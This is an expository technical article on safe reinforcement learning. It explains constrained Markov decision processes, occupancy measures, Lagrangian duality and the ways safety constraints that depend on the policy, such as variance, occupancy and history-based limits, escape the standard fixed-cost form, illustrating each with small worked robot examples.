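# Safe reinforcement learning when the safety constraint depends on the policy

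## Constrained Markov decision processes with fixed costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to earn more. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the learner to limit harm. For example, a delivery robot should arrive quickly and seldom hit anything. Combining these aims in a single reward works badly, because someone has to decide in advance how many seconds of delay one collision is worth. Designers therefore usually measure harm separately, as a cost, and the learner maximises reward while keeping that cost within a limit.

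The standard mathematical form of this idea is the constrained Markov decision process. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) traces the methods for solving small cases to the 1980s. Most later work cites Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. In the standard form, each action in each state has a fixed cost, whatever else the learner does. Many safety requirements break that assumption because an action may be harmless under one plan and disastrous under another, or because the surroundings may respond to the learner's behaviour. Seeing what goes wrong in those cases is hard without first understanding the fixed-cost version, where nearly everything works.

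### The model

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a learner that makes a sequence of decisions. At each step the world is in some state s, and the learner picks an action a and earns a reward r(s, a). The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. Later rewards count for less, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. The starting state is drawn from a distribution ρ.

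A policy π is a rule giving, for each state, the probability of each action. If it always puts probability 1 on a single action, it is deterministic. The learner's score is the expected total reward,

R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the expectation averages over the start, the random transitions and the policy's own random choices.

The constrained version adds a cost function c(s, a), a number for the harm of each state-action pair, and a limit d, the largest amount of harm allowed. The expected total cost C(π) has the same form as R(π), with c in place of r. The problem is then

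maximise R(π) over all policies, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A fixed-cost constraint has the form C(π) ≤ d, where the cost function c is the same for every policy. A problem may have several cost functions, each with its own limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) puts this form first among seven common ways to write a safety requirement, and says it is popular because cost accumulates the same way reward does.

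In a small example, a robot makes one decision and then stops. It can go fast, with reward 1 and cost 1, or slow, with reward 0.4 and cost 0. Let p be the probability of going fast. The expected reward is p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.6p, and the expected cost is p. If the limit on expected cost is 0.3, the best policy is p = 0.3, with an expected reward of 0.58.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

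The problem is trivial with one decision but looks much harder with many, because the probability of being in a given state at step ten depends on the choices made at steps one to nine. This makes C(π) a complicated function of the policy's probabilities.

Averaging two safe policies can produce an unsafe one, so the set of safe policies is not convex. The standard optimisation guarantees usually fail for non-convex problems. Suppose policy A enters a workshop and drives slowly inside, while policy B never enters but would drive fast if it did. Only fast driving in the workshop does harm, so both policies have zero cost. If we average their action probabilities in each state, the resulting policy enters half the time and, once inside, drives fast half the time, so a quarter of its runs do harm.

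A change of variables removes the trouble. Instead of the policy's probabilities, consider its occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state-action pair:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Since the total cost is a sum over time steps, and each step contributes c(s, a) with the probability of being at (s, a), swapping the order of the two sums gives

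C(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ x(s, a) c(s, a),

summing over all state-action pairs. The same holds for reward. Expected total cost is just cost times occupancy, added up, and so it is linear in x. (Some presentations, including the one by Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, leave out the factor 1 / (1 − γ). With shares that add up to 1, this changes the scale of the limit.)

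Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. The learner can only spend time in a state if it starts there or arrives there, which gives one equation for each state s:

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The left side is the time spent in s. On the right are the share due to starting in s and the share that flows in from elsewhere. These are the flow equations. Together with x(s, a) ≥ 0 they describe the occupancy measures completely: every policy's occupancy measure satisfies them, and any x that satisfies them belongs to some policy. That policy is easy to recover, since it chooses action a in state s with probability

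π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′).

In states that the policy never reaches, any choice will do.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), which follows Altman's book, gives a short proof of the correspondence and shows that memory offers no advantage under fixed-cost constraints. For any policy, even one that remembers its whole history, the formula above produces a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure x, and hence the same expected reward and expected cost. The argument uses only the fact that x determines both expected totals, so it fails for a requirement that x does not determine, such as a limit on how widely the total cost varies from run to run.

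Averaging the two occupancy measures, rather than the action probabilities, gives the correct result in the workshop example. The recovered policy enters the workshop half the time. All the time recorded there comes from policy A, which drives slowly, so the recovered policy also always drives slowly in the workshop and its cost is zero.

With finitely many states and actions, the flow equations and sign conditions define a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces. Planning is then a linear program that maximises a linear function of x over this polytope, subject to one further linear inequality for each cost limit. Standard solvers can solve it when the numbers of states and actions are moderate and the transition probabilities are known. If any policy meets the cost limits, there is an optimal policy among those that do.

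### Why the best policy may have to randomise

A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible polytope. Without a cost limit, the corners correspond to deterministic policies, so an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. A cost limit cuts through the polytope and creates new corners. With one limit, each new corner lies on an edge between two original corners, so it corresponds to a mixture of two deterministic policies.

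For the robot, the polytope is the segment from p = 0 to p = 1, with corners at "always slow" and "always fast". The limit restricts p to at most 0.3, and the optimum is at p = 0.3. Without randomising, the robot would always have to go slow and would get 0.4 instead of 0.58.

An optimal policy needs little randomness. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove that, under mild conditions, a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies solves a problem with J constraints and undiscounted total costs. For long-run average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens this bound by counting only the independent constraints among those that bind at the optimum. In that setting, the learner can draw one deterministic policy at random before the first step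 and follow it permanently. Discounted problems with J constraints also have an optimal memoryless policy that randomises in at most J states.

Randomised policies are still awkward in practice. A car that brakes with probability 0.7 is hard to explain to an inspector, and the 2020 blog post acknowledges that accountability may be a reason to require deterministic policies. This restriction can reduce reward, and it also makes the problem harder to solve. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently on all large instances. The proof encodes the problem of finding a tour that visits every point of a network exactly once.

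A second difference from the unconstrained case is that there may be no single policy that is best from every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this with a two-state example in which only the first step counts. From the left state the learner can stay, with reward 0 and cost 0, or cross, with reward 1 and cost 1. From the right state it can only stay, with reward 1 and cost −1. The limit on expected cost is 0. If the process starts on the left with probability 0.6, the learner can cross at most two times in three. If that probability is 0.8, it can cross at most one time in four. The negative cost of starting on the right offsets the cost of crossing from the left, so the learner must cross less often when right starts are rarer. Even a fixed-cost constraint therefore limits the policy's expected cost over everything that might happen, rather than labelling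 each action safe or unsafe.

### The multiplier as a price

Linear programs of this kind need a list of all the states and the transition probabilities between them. A learner with camera images for states has neither. Most practical algorithms therefore turn the limit into a penalty, by way of the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of cost. If reward and cost share the same discount factor, maximising L for a fixed λ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r(s, a) − λ c(s, a), so any existing algorithm applies.

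Let g(λ) be the largest value of L over all policies for a fixed multiplier λ ≥ 0. This value is at least the optimum of the constrained problem, because a policy that satisfies the constraint incurs no net penalty. The tightest such upper bound is the minimum of g(λ) over λ, and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the constrained optimum. If the gap is zero, the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal value for some λ.

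For the robot, L = 0.4 + 0.3λ + (0.6 − λ)p. When λ is below 0.6, the coefficient of p is positive, so the best p is 1 and g(λ) = 1 − 0.7λ. When λ is above 0.6, the best p is 0 and g(λ) = 0.4 + 0.3λ. The minimum of g is 0.58, at λ = 0.6, where the two lines cross. This equals the true optimum, so the gap is zero. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best expected reward rises as the designer relaxes the limit, so moving the limit from 0.3 to 0.31 adds 0.6 × 0.01. If the robot could not randomise and had to follow a deterministic policy, g would be the same but the true optimum would be only 0.4, leaving a gap of 0.18.

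It is less obvious that the gap closes in general, because the safe policies do not form a convex set. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that it does for continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and costs and a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). They consider the best achievable reward as a function of the limit. Mixing the occupancy measures of the best policies for two limits in equal parts gives the occupancy measure of some policy, which meets the limit halfway between and earns the average of the two rewards. The best reward at the halfway limit is therefore at least that average, so the function is concave, and a standard theorem of convex analysis then gives a zero gap. Altman had already shown, for countably many states and under suitable conditions,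 that the corresponding pair of linear programs has no gap.

In the finite case, linear programming duality makes the gap zero whenever some policy meets the limit. Strict feasibility adds an upper bound on the optimal multipliers. Without it, an algorithm that searches for the right multiplier may have no such bound to work with. For example, if the robot's limit is 0, only "always slow" qualifies, and every multiplier of 0.6 or more gives the same value of g.

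The result still holds fairly well when the policy is approximated. In practice, policies are neural networks with finitely many parameters, and Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can come within ε of any policy, the loss is at most proportional to ε / (1 − γ). They tested this on a grid with a safe bridge and a shorter unsafe one, and the gap grew as they made the policy's representation coarser. They also acknowledge that most networks in use output only the mean, and perhaps the variance, of a distribution over actions, which doesn't meet the theorem's requirement.

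Strong duality can fail when the problem's structure changes. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers the case where the transition probabilities are known only within a range and the constraint must hold in the worst case. The worst case can differ from policy to policy, so the objective and constraint are no longer linear on a single polytope. The paper constructs an example with a positive duality gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a point.

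### Finding the price is not finding the policy

Since nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, algorithms adjust it as they go. After each round of learning the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + α (C(π) − d)),

where α is a small step size. If the policy costs too much, the price goes up; if there is room to spare, the price comes down.

Suppose we run this on the robot with α = 0.1, starting from λ = 0. Going fast carries no penalty at first, so the best policy is p = 1, the cost exceeds the limit by 0.7, and λ rises by 0.07 a round. After nine rounds λ has passed 0.6 and the best policy switches to always going slow. The cost is now 0.3 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.03 a round until going fast is best again. In the long run, the rises and falls balance when the robot goes fast in 30% of rounds. This is exactly the right behaviour on average, but no single round uses the policy with p =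 0.3. Knowing the exact value of λ would not help either, because at λ = 0.6 every p from 0 to 1 maximises the Lagrangian.

The toy example does not exaggerate the difficulty. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), written by the same four researchers two years after the zero-gap result, describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. No fixed weighting of the three rewards reliably teaches it to do so. If the agent keeps acting while the multiplier is being updated, its long-run averages are guaranteed to meet the requirements, and its reward to come within a margin of the optimum proportional to the step size. If the updates stop, the guarantee no longer covers the policy the agent has at that point. The researchers therefore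 use state augmentation (adding a variable to the state so that the policy can react to it) to make the multiplier part of the state, and they keep updating it after deployment.

Another option is to reverse the usual speeds and update the multiplier fast and the policy slowly. In a simulation with one state and two actions in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, whichever of the two moved slowly settled, while the other kept oscillating. The post's author had seen no complete analysis of the scheme, so it is better treated as a suggestion than as a result. For a small problem, one can also draw one of the past policies at random at the start of each run, which reproduces the right mixture.

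### What an expected-cost limit covers

Suppose the robot meets the limit with p = 0.3. Over a thousand runs, about 300 will have cost 1 and about 700 will have cost 0. The limit applies to the average over runs, so the policy satisfies it even though about 30% of runs exceed it more than threefold. A policy with cost 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and cost 30 in the remaining one would also meet the limit. If no run, or no single step, may exceed some level, the designer needs a different constraint.

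The average also gives more weight to earlier harm. With γ = 0.99, harm a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% of the same harm now, so a policy can meet its limit partly by delaying harm. A designer who cares equally about early and late harm has to account for this when choosing the discount factor or the length of a run.

Finally, the constraint C(π) ≤ d applies only to the final policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that two well-known methods built on multipliers and penalties do not guarantee that the constraint holds during learning. In the run above, the robot goes fast every time for the first nine rounds, at a cost of 1 against a limit of 0.3, and the problem as stated allows this.

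## What it means for a constraint to depend on the policy

A limit on expected total cost is one case of a wider form that Wachi and colleagues use to compare safety requirements:

maximise R(π) over all policies, subject to f(π) ≤ 0.

The safety constraint function f gives each policy a number, and the policy counts as safe when that number is at most zero. For a fixed-cost constraint, f(π) = C(π) − d. A different f might measure how much the total cost varies between runs, or how likely a run is to pass through a dangerous state.

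The term "policy-dependent" seems to apply to all of these constraints, not just some of them, because the function f takes a policy as its input. Even under a fixed-cost constraint, a robot that goes fast more often has a higher C(π).

Under a fixed-cost constraint, changing the policy changes the occupancy measure x but not the cost function c or the limit d, so the designer can write both down before choosing any policy. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, describe the standard objective in the same way, as occupancy multiplied by a "policy-independent reward". They then study constraints g(x) ≤ 0 in which g can be a curved function of x. The nearest thing to a cost function is then the slope of g, the rate at which g rises as the policy spends more time in a given state-action pair. When g is curved,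 this slope varies with x, so how much an action adds to g depends on how often the policy already takes it.

A constraint is policy-dependent if no finite list of fixed-cost constraints can express it using the original states, or if its cost, limit or permitted actions must be computed from a policy. The first condition depends only on which policies the constraint accepts, not on how it is written. For example, C(π)² ≤ d² looks nonlinear, but if costs are never negative, it accepts exactly the same policies as C(π) ≤ d.

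### Four kinds of dependence

The safety constraint may be a nonlinear function of the occupancy measure x, so that f(π) = g(x), where g is not a weighted sum of the shares of time in x. For example, a patrol robot may have to keep the entropy of x, which measures how evenly it spreads its time, above a set level.

The function f may instead depend on the distribution of total cost. Let Z be the total cost of a single run, which varies by chance. C(π) is the average of Z, but f might use the variance of Z or the probability that Z exceeds some threshold. "At most one delivery in a thousand may cause serious damage" is a constraint of this kind.

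Other requirements concern single actions. The learner may take action a in state s only if taking a and then following its policy π keeps it out of danger. For example, driving fast towards a junction is acceptable only if the policy is to brake at the next step.

Finally, the cost, the limit or the transition probabilities may change with the policy, so that c, d or P becomes c_π, d_π or P_π. Pedestrians who learn that a delivery robot always stops for them may start stepping out in front of it, and driving at the same speed on the same street then does more harm. A limit can also depend on the policy because of how the designer calculates it. For example, Wachi and colleagues turn a limit on the total cost into limits for each step by averaging the budget left under the policy.

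This vocabulary is not standard. Authors who write "policy-dependent" are usually describing feasible regions, the states from which a given policy stays safe. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, define a "policy-dependent feasible set" and distinguish it from the safe set, which contains every state that does not currently violate a constraint. A car heading for a wall is in the safe set until it hits the wall, but it is never in the feasible set of a policy that does not brake. Ying and colleagues apply the same adjective to the slope of a constraint. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) uses "safety constraint function" for the expected total cost, without subtracting the limit. Constraints on occupancy are often called "convex", and constraints on whole runs are often called "non-Markovian",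 meaning that the current state and action do not determine the cost.

### The linearity test

Constraints on occupancy or total cost can be tested geometrically, by examining the set of occupancy measures of all safe policies. Under fixed-cost constraints this set is a polytope, because each limit makes one flat cut through the flow polytope, the set of all occupancy measures. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on this description to treat the fixed-cost problem as a convex program.

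The converse also holds. Suppose that x determines whether a policy is safe, and that the safe occupancy measures form a polytope. Finitely many linear inequalities define this polytope. Each inequality gives a fixed-cost constraint, with its coefficients as the cost function and its right-hand side, suitably scaled, as the limit. A requirement therefore reduces to fixed-cost constraints if and only if policies with the same occupancy measure are either all safe or all unsafe, and the safe occupancy measures form a polytope.

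Suppose a robot makes one choice between slow, medium and fast, and the designer wants it to stay near an equal split. The possible occupancy measures form a triangle. If no speed's share may differ from one third by more than 0.1, six linear inequalities cut a hexagon out of the triangle. One of them gives fast driving a cost of 1 and sets a limit of about 0.43. The requirement on how the policy spreads its choice across the speeds is therefore equivalent to six fixed-cost constraints.

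If the designer instead limits the straight-line distance from the equal split to 0.1, the safe set is a disc. Finitely many straight cuts cannot produce a disc, so this version fails the test. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) makes the same distinction for constraints that keep a policy near an expert's occupancy measure. Limits on the sum of the differences or on the largest difference give a linear program, while a limit on straight-line distance gives a second-order cone program, which is harder but still convex. The failure is mild because a polygon with enough sides can approximate the disc as closely as needed, and averaging the occupancy measures of two safe policies still gives the occupancy measure of a safe policy.

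Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves a version of the test for finite lists of policies that a designer has marked acceptable or unacceptable. Fixed-cost constraints can separate the two lists if and only if no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the acceptable policies' occupancy measures. When this condition holds, a separate linear constraint can exclude each unacceptable policy, so the designer never needs more constraints than unacceptable policies.

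Fixed-cost constraints can therefore express any division of deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable, as long as no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. This is because the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy is a corner of the flow polytope, and a corner is never an average of other points in the polytope. The number of constraints may be very large, since it can grow with the number of unacceptable policies.

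Miura's example is a process with two states and two actions, in which the learner should use the second action in exactly one state, no matter which. No single reward function makes exactly those two policies optimal, but two limits on how often the learner takes the second action are enough to pick them out. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted count of that action lies between 0 and 10. Requiring at least 2 and at most 8 excludes the policies that use it in both states or in neither. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) cites the result as proof that constrained problems can express strictly more tasks of this type than a single reward can.

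In this example, whether the second action is acceptable in one state depends on what the policy does in the other. The example passes despite this apparent policy dependence, but only because the lists leave out randomized policies. A policy that tosses a fair coin in each state also scores between 2 and 8, so the two limits accept it.

### A variance limit that fails the test

The one-decision robot from the fixed-cost case shows a more serious failure. It goes fast with probability p, at a cost of 1, and slow otherwise, at no cost. The total cost Z is 0 or 1, so Z² = Z and both have an average of p. The variance is therefore

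Var(Z) = E[Z²] − (E[Z])² = p − p² = p(1 − p).

Suppose the designer limits the variance to 0.09. The variance p(1 − p) equals 0.09 at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 and is higher between them, so the safe policies are those with p at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

No set of fixed-cost constraints gives this result. The occupancy measure consists of the two shares p and 1 − p, so a fixed-cost constraint has the form up + v(1 − p) ≤ w for some numbers u, v and w. The values of p that satisfy any number of such constraints, even infinitely many, form an interval. An interval that contains 0 and 1 also contains 0.5, where the variance is 0.25. In Miura's terms, an unacceptable policy is the average of two acceptable ones.

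The slope of the constraint is 1 − 2p, which is 0.8 at p = 0.1 and −0.8 at p = 0.9. So going fast slightly more often counts as harm under a mostly slow policy and as an improvement under a mostly fast one.

A policy of always going fast has zero variance, so it satisfies the constraint. It also earns the highest reward, so a learner that maximises reward under this constraint will choose it and incur the full cost of 1 on every run. This is a serious problem for using variance as a safety measure. Variance measures how predictable the harm is, so harm that is the same on every run has zero variance. Wachi and colleagues mention the variance constraint but leave it out of their main comparison. They note that it is particularly useful in finance, where predictability is valuable in itself.

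The natural fix is to limit the expected cost as well. If it may not exceed 0.3, only the policies with p at most 0.1 remain. These form an interval, and a single fixed-cost constraint with a limit of 0.1 would accept the same policies. The test therefore applies to all the requirements together, and its result can change with the limits chosen. For example, any variance limit of 0.25 or more accepts every policy of this robot, and so passes the test trivially.

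A variance limit can rule out some policies without leaving a gap in the safe set. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) consider one decision between an action whose reward has mean and variance 0 and another whose reward has mean and variance 1. If the learner picks the risky action with probability p, the variance is 2p − p², which rises steadily from 0 to 1 as p does. A limit of one half therefore allows only values of p from 0 to about 0.29, so the safe set is an interval even though the variance is nonlinear in p.

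Gaps appear easily when there are several decisions. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012) gives an eight-state example in which each action earns 1 or −1. The learner can reach an expected total of −2, 0 or 2 with no variance, but only by acting deterministically. Every expected total in between requires randomisation, which adds some variance.

### What the occupancy measure leaves out

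The robot above makes only one decision, so its occupancy measure fully describes a run. When a run has several steps, the occupancy measure shows how often the policy takes each action in each state, but not whether two events occur in the same runs.

Suppose a robot leaves its depot twice. Each time it takes either the road, at a cost of 1, or a footpath, at no cost. Consider three policies. One tosses a coin at the start and takes the same route on both trips, another tosses a new coin before each trip, and a third tosses a coin for the first trip and then switches. All three use the road on half of all first trips and half of all second trips, so they have the same occupancy measure and the same expected cost of 1. The risks differ:

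| Policy | Total cost of a run | Variance | Runs that ever use the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same route twice | 0 or 2 | 1 | 50% |
| New coin each trip | 0, 1 or 2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Switch routes | always 1 | 0 | 100% |

A variance limit of 0.25 accepts only the switching policy, while a rule that at most 60% of runs may touch the road accepts only the policy that repeats its route. No fixed-cost constraint can make either distinction, because it assigns all three policies the same value. The two rules also rank the policies in opposite orders, so a designer who wants to limit risk has to specify which risk.

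Oddly, the switching policy gets its low variance by taking the costly road only when the first trip was harmless. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe the same behaviour in a decision maker who, after unexpectedly large early rewards, seeks losses to keep the variance down.

Two of these policies need memory, since a robot at the depot must recall its first route. Memory offers no advantage for expected totals, but it does in another of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, where the variance of the total must be zero. The learner can leave at once with nothing, or stay, receive 0 or 1 at random, and then choose to add 0 or 1. A learner that remembers the first number can choose the other and always end with a total of 1, while a learner without that memory has to leave with nothing. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the general point that for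 many measures of risk, some policy with memory does better than every memoryless one.

If the learner has no memory, the distinction between occupancy and total cost largely disappears. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) proves that two memoryless policies have the same occupancy measure if and only if they produce the same distribution over whole runs. This is because x determines the policy's choices in every state it reaches, and those choices determine the distribution over runs. For memoryless policies, then, a limit on the distribution of total cost is also a limit on x, usually a nonlinear one. The paper restricts its results to memoryless policies and says that many, but not all, carry over to policies with memory. The depot example shows that this equivalence fails for policies with memory.

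A constraint whose cost depends on history can also depend on the policy if the state leaves out that history. Suppose that, under the 60% rule, the robot's state records only that it is at the depot. Taking the road counts against the limit only if the run has not used it before. On the second trip, the average cost of taking the road is therefore 0 under the policy that repeats its route, 0.5 under the policy that flips a new coin, and 1 under the policy that switches routes. The state and action are the same in all three cases, so the difference in average cost comes from the policy.

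Recording in the state whether the agent has already used the road removes the dependence, because the charge is then a fixed function of state and action. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses this kind of state augmentation to turn a limit on the probability of an unsafe run into a fixed-cost constraint on a larger state. The designer's choice of what to record in the state therefore partly determines whether a constraint depends on the policy.

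Designers sometimes do not know what information to record about a run. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, argue that state descriptions often lack the detail needed to judge safety one step at a time, though a person can still recognise an unsafe run on seeing it. They train a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, on stretches of behaviour labelled "safe" or "unsafe". The policy receives this summary along with the state and must keep the proportion of safe runs above a threshold. In their experiments, a policy that received only the state could not fully meet this requirement. The network only estimates safety, so the quality of the labels limits how safe the policy can be.

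### Seven common formulations under the test

The seven formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues fall into three groups under the linearity test. The last column gives the fixed-cost version or the information the state would need to contain.

| A policy is safe if | Fixed-cost on the original states? | How to express it |
|---|---|---|
| its expected total cost is within the limit | Yes | already in the standard form |
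| its expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states is within the limit | Yes | cost 1 in each unsafe state |
| the cost of every step is certain to stay within one constant limit | Yes | no time in pairs whose cost exceeds the limit |
| its expected cost at each step is within that step's limit | Yes, if the state includes the step number | one linear limit per step |
| the cost of each step is certain to stay within that step's limit | Yes, if the state includes the step number | no time in the pairs forbidden at that step |
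| the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is within the limit | No, in general | add a record of any earlier entry |
| the total cost of a run is certain to stay within the limit | No, in general | add the budget left |

The step number is a modest requirement, since the survey uses runs of fixed length. For such problems, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) defines a separate occupancy measure for each step and shows that linear constraints describe them all. So five of the seven formulations are fixed-cost constraints, although only one looks like one. For instance, the survey writes the limits on expected cost per step as a maximum over steps, which is nonlinear. But a maximum is at most zero exactly when each of its terms is, and each term is linear.

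A limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state is linear in some useful special cases. If a run ends as soon as it enters an unsafe state, it can enter at most once, so the probability of entering equals the expected number of entries. If the permitted probability is zero, the policy must spend no time in unsafe states, which is also a linear requirement.

In the three formulations that require certainty, the survey defines f as one minus a probability or one minus a product of probabilities, so f is never negative. This means no policy can be strictly inside the limit, so Slater's condition fails and the usual bound on the multiplier no longer applies.

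The test reveals little about the other two kinds of dependence. "Never drive fast in the workshop" is a fixed-cost constraint with a limit of zero, so it passes the test as a requirement on whole policies. But a learner at the workshop door must choose one action, and whether entering is harmful depends on how fast the learner drives once inside. The fixed cost of entering is zero either way. The set of permitted actions therefore depends on the policy, even though the constraint does not.

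When the surroundings react to the policy, the test can detect a problem without identifying its cause. Suppose a robot goes fast with probability p, and pedestrians keep clear of robots known for speed, so that a fast run costs 1 − p instead of 1. The expected cost is then p(1 − p), the same function as the variance, and a limit of 0.09 again rules out every p between 0.1 and 0.9. Here, though, the robot that always goes fast passes because it does no harm. If the transition probabilities also depend on the policy, so do the flow equations, and the linear limits no longer cut a single fixed polytope.

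## Constraints on how a policy distributes its time

Some safety requirements concern how a policy distributes its time across states and actions, not the harm of any one action. For example, a patrol robot must not neglect a room, and a hospital may want a dosing policy to stay close to what its doctors already do. Such requirements have the form g(x) ≤ 0, where the occupancy measure x describes how the policy distributes its time. If the safe set has a curved boundary, no finite list of fixed-cost constraints can express it. If g is convex, planning is still tractable, and the main drawback is that the usual learning algorithms no longer apply directly.

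### Caps, coverage and distance from a reference

Let x_ref be the occupancy measure of a reference policy, a fixed policy from which the learner may depart only by a stated distance. The common requirements are:

| Requirement | Condition on x | Safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the time spent in state s | Σₐ x(s, a) ≤ m(s) | flat sides |
| Minimum entropy | −Σ x log x ≥ h | convex, curved |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference | Σ x log(x / x_ref) ≤ δ | convex, curved |
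| Chi-squared (χ²) divergence from the reference | Σ x² / x_ref − 1 ≤ δ | convex, curved |
| Coverage of features φ | smallest eigenvalue of Σ x φφᵀ ≥ κ | convex, usually curved |

A cap on state density is a fixed-cost constraint, with cost 1 in the capped state and 0 elsewhere. Feature coverage comes from *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020), which describes each state-action pair by a feature vector φ and aims for the policy's experience to vary in every direction of the feature space. For any one direction v, the condition Σ x (v·φ)² ≥ κ is linear in x. The eigenvalue condition imposes this for every direction, so it amounts to infinitely many fixed-cost constraints.

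A minimum on entropy gives a convex safe set, but a maximum does not. For example, "always room 1" and "always room 2" both have zero entropy, while an even mixture of the two has entropy 0.69, so a maximum below 0.69 allows both policies but excludes the mixture. This makes it harder to require a robot to be predictable than to require it to spread its time. A rule that the policy must stay at least some distance from a known bad policy is harder for the same reason.

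### Why Bellman's equation fails

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on Bellman's equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discount factor γ times the value of the next state. Because rewards add up, the learner can work out the best continuation from a state regardless of what it would have done elsewhere.

When a constraint is a curved function of how the policy distributes its time, a state may have no fixed value of its own. Suppose a patrol robot starts at the north door half the time and at the south door the other half, and can inspect either the east room or the west room from each door. The designer requires equal time in both rooms. If the policy sends the robot west from the south door, it should send it east from the north door, and vice versa. The learner therefore can't look up a fixed value for the east room at the north door,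 because the room's worth depends on a choice made in runs that never pass through that door.

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues conclude that the value function is not well defined for such problems, which rules out Q-learning and other methods that estimate it. This problem only affects dynamic programming, which solves a problem state by state. It is still possible to plan over occupancy measures by maximising Σ x r subject to the flow equations, x ≥ 0 and g(x) ≤ 0. When g is convex, this is a convex program, so any local optimum is a global one, and standard solvers can handle it under the same conditions as the linear program for fixed costs. The formula that recovers a policy from x is unchanged.

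A mixture of two deterministic policies is enough to reach the optimum under a single fixed-cost constraint, but under a single curved constraint the optimum may lie in the interior of the flow polytope and require a mixture of more than two.

### The gradient as a temporary cost

Suppose the patrol robot chooses one of three rooms at each step, so that x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) gives its share of time in each. The designer wants it to stay near an equal split:

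g(x) = Σ (xᵢ − 1/3)² − 0.02 ≤ 0.

The slope of g with respect to xᵢ is 2(xᵢ − 1/3). The slopes are +0.33, −0.07 and −0.27 at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), while the first slope is −0.27 at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Both policies exceed the limit by 0.027, but more time in room 1 increases the violation under the first policy and reduces it under the second.

For small changes of policy, g behaves almost exactly like a fixed-cost constraint whose cost function is this list of slopes, the gradient. The gradient can therefore serve as a temporary cost near the current policy. Since g is convex, its tangent at the current policy never lies above it. Any policy where the tangent exceeds the limit is therefore unsafe, but a policy where the tangent stays within the limit may still be unsafe.

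In *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) use a theorem by Matthieu Geist and colleagues to interpret the gradient. If a large crowd of robots all follow the policy, the gradient gives the reward for being in each room, which depends on how crowded the room is. The policy optimises the concave objective exactly when no single robot could get more reward by going elsewhere while the rewards stay the same.

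### Why one fixed reward is not enough

It is not generally possible to find the right reward function once and then train an ordinary learner on it. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, in a lemma that Çelikok and colleagues restate, that for some processes and some concave objectives, no fixed reward function has the same set of optimal policies as the objective. Every fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, whereas an objective such as entropy may have none. A reward of zero everywhere makes the maximum-entropy policy optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too.

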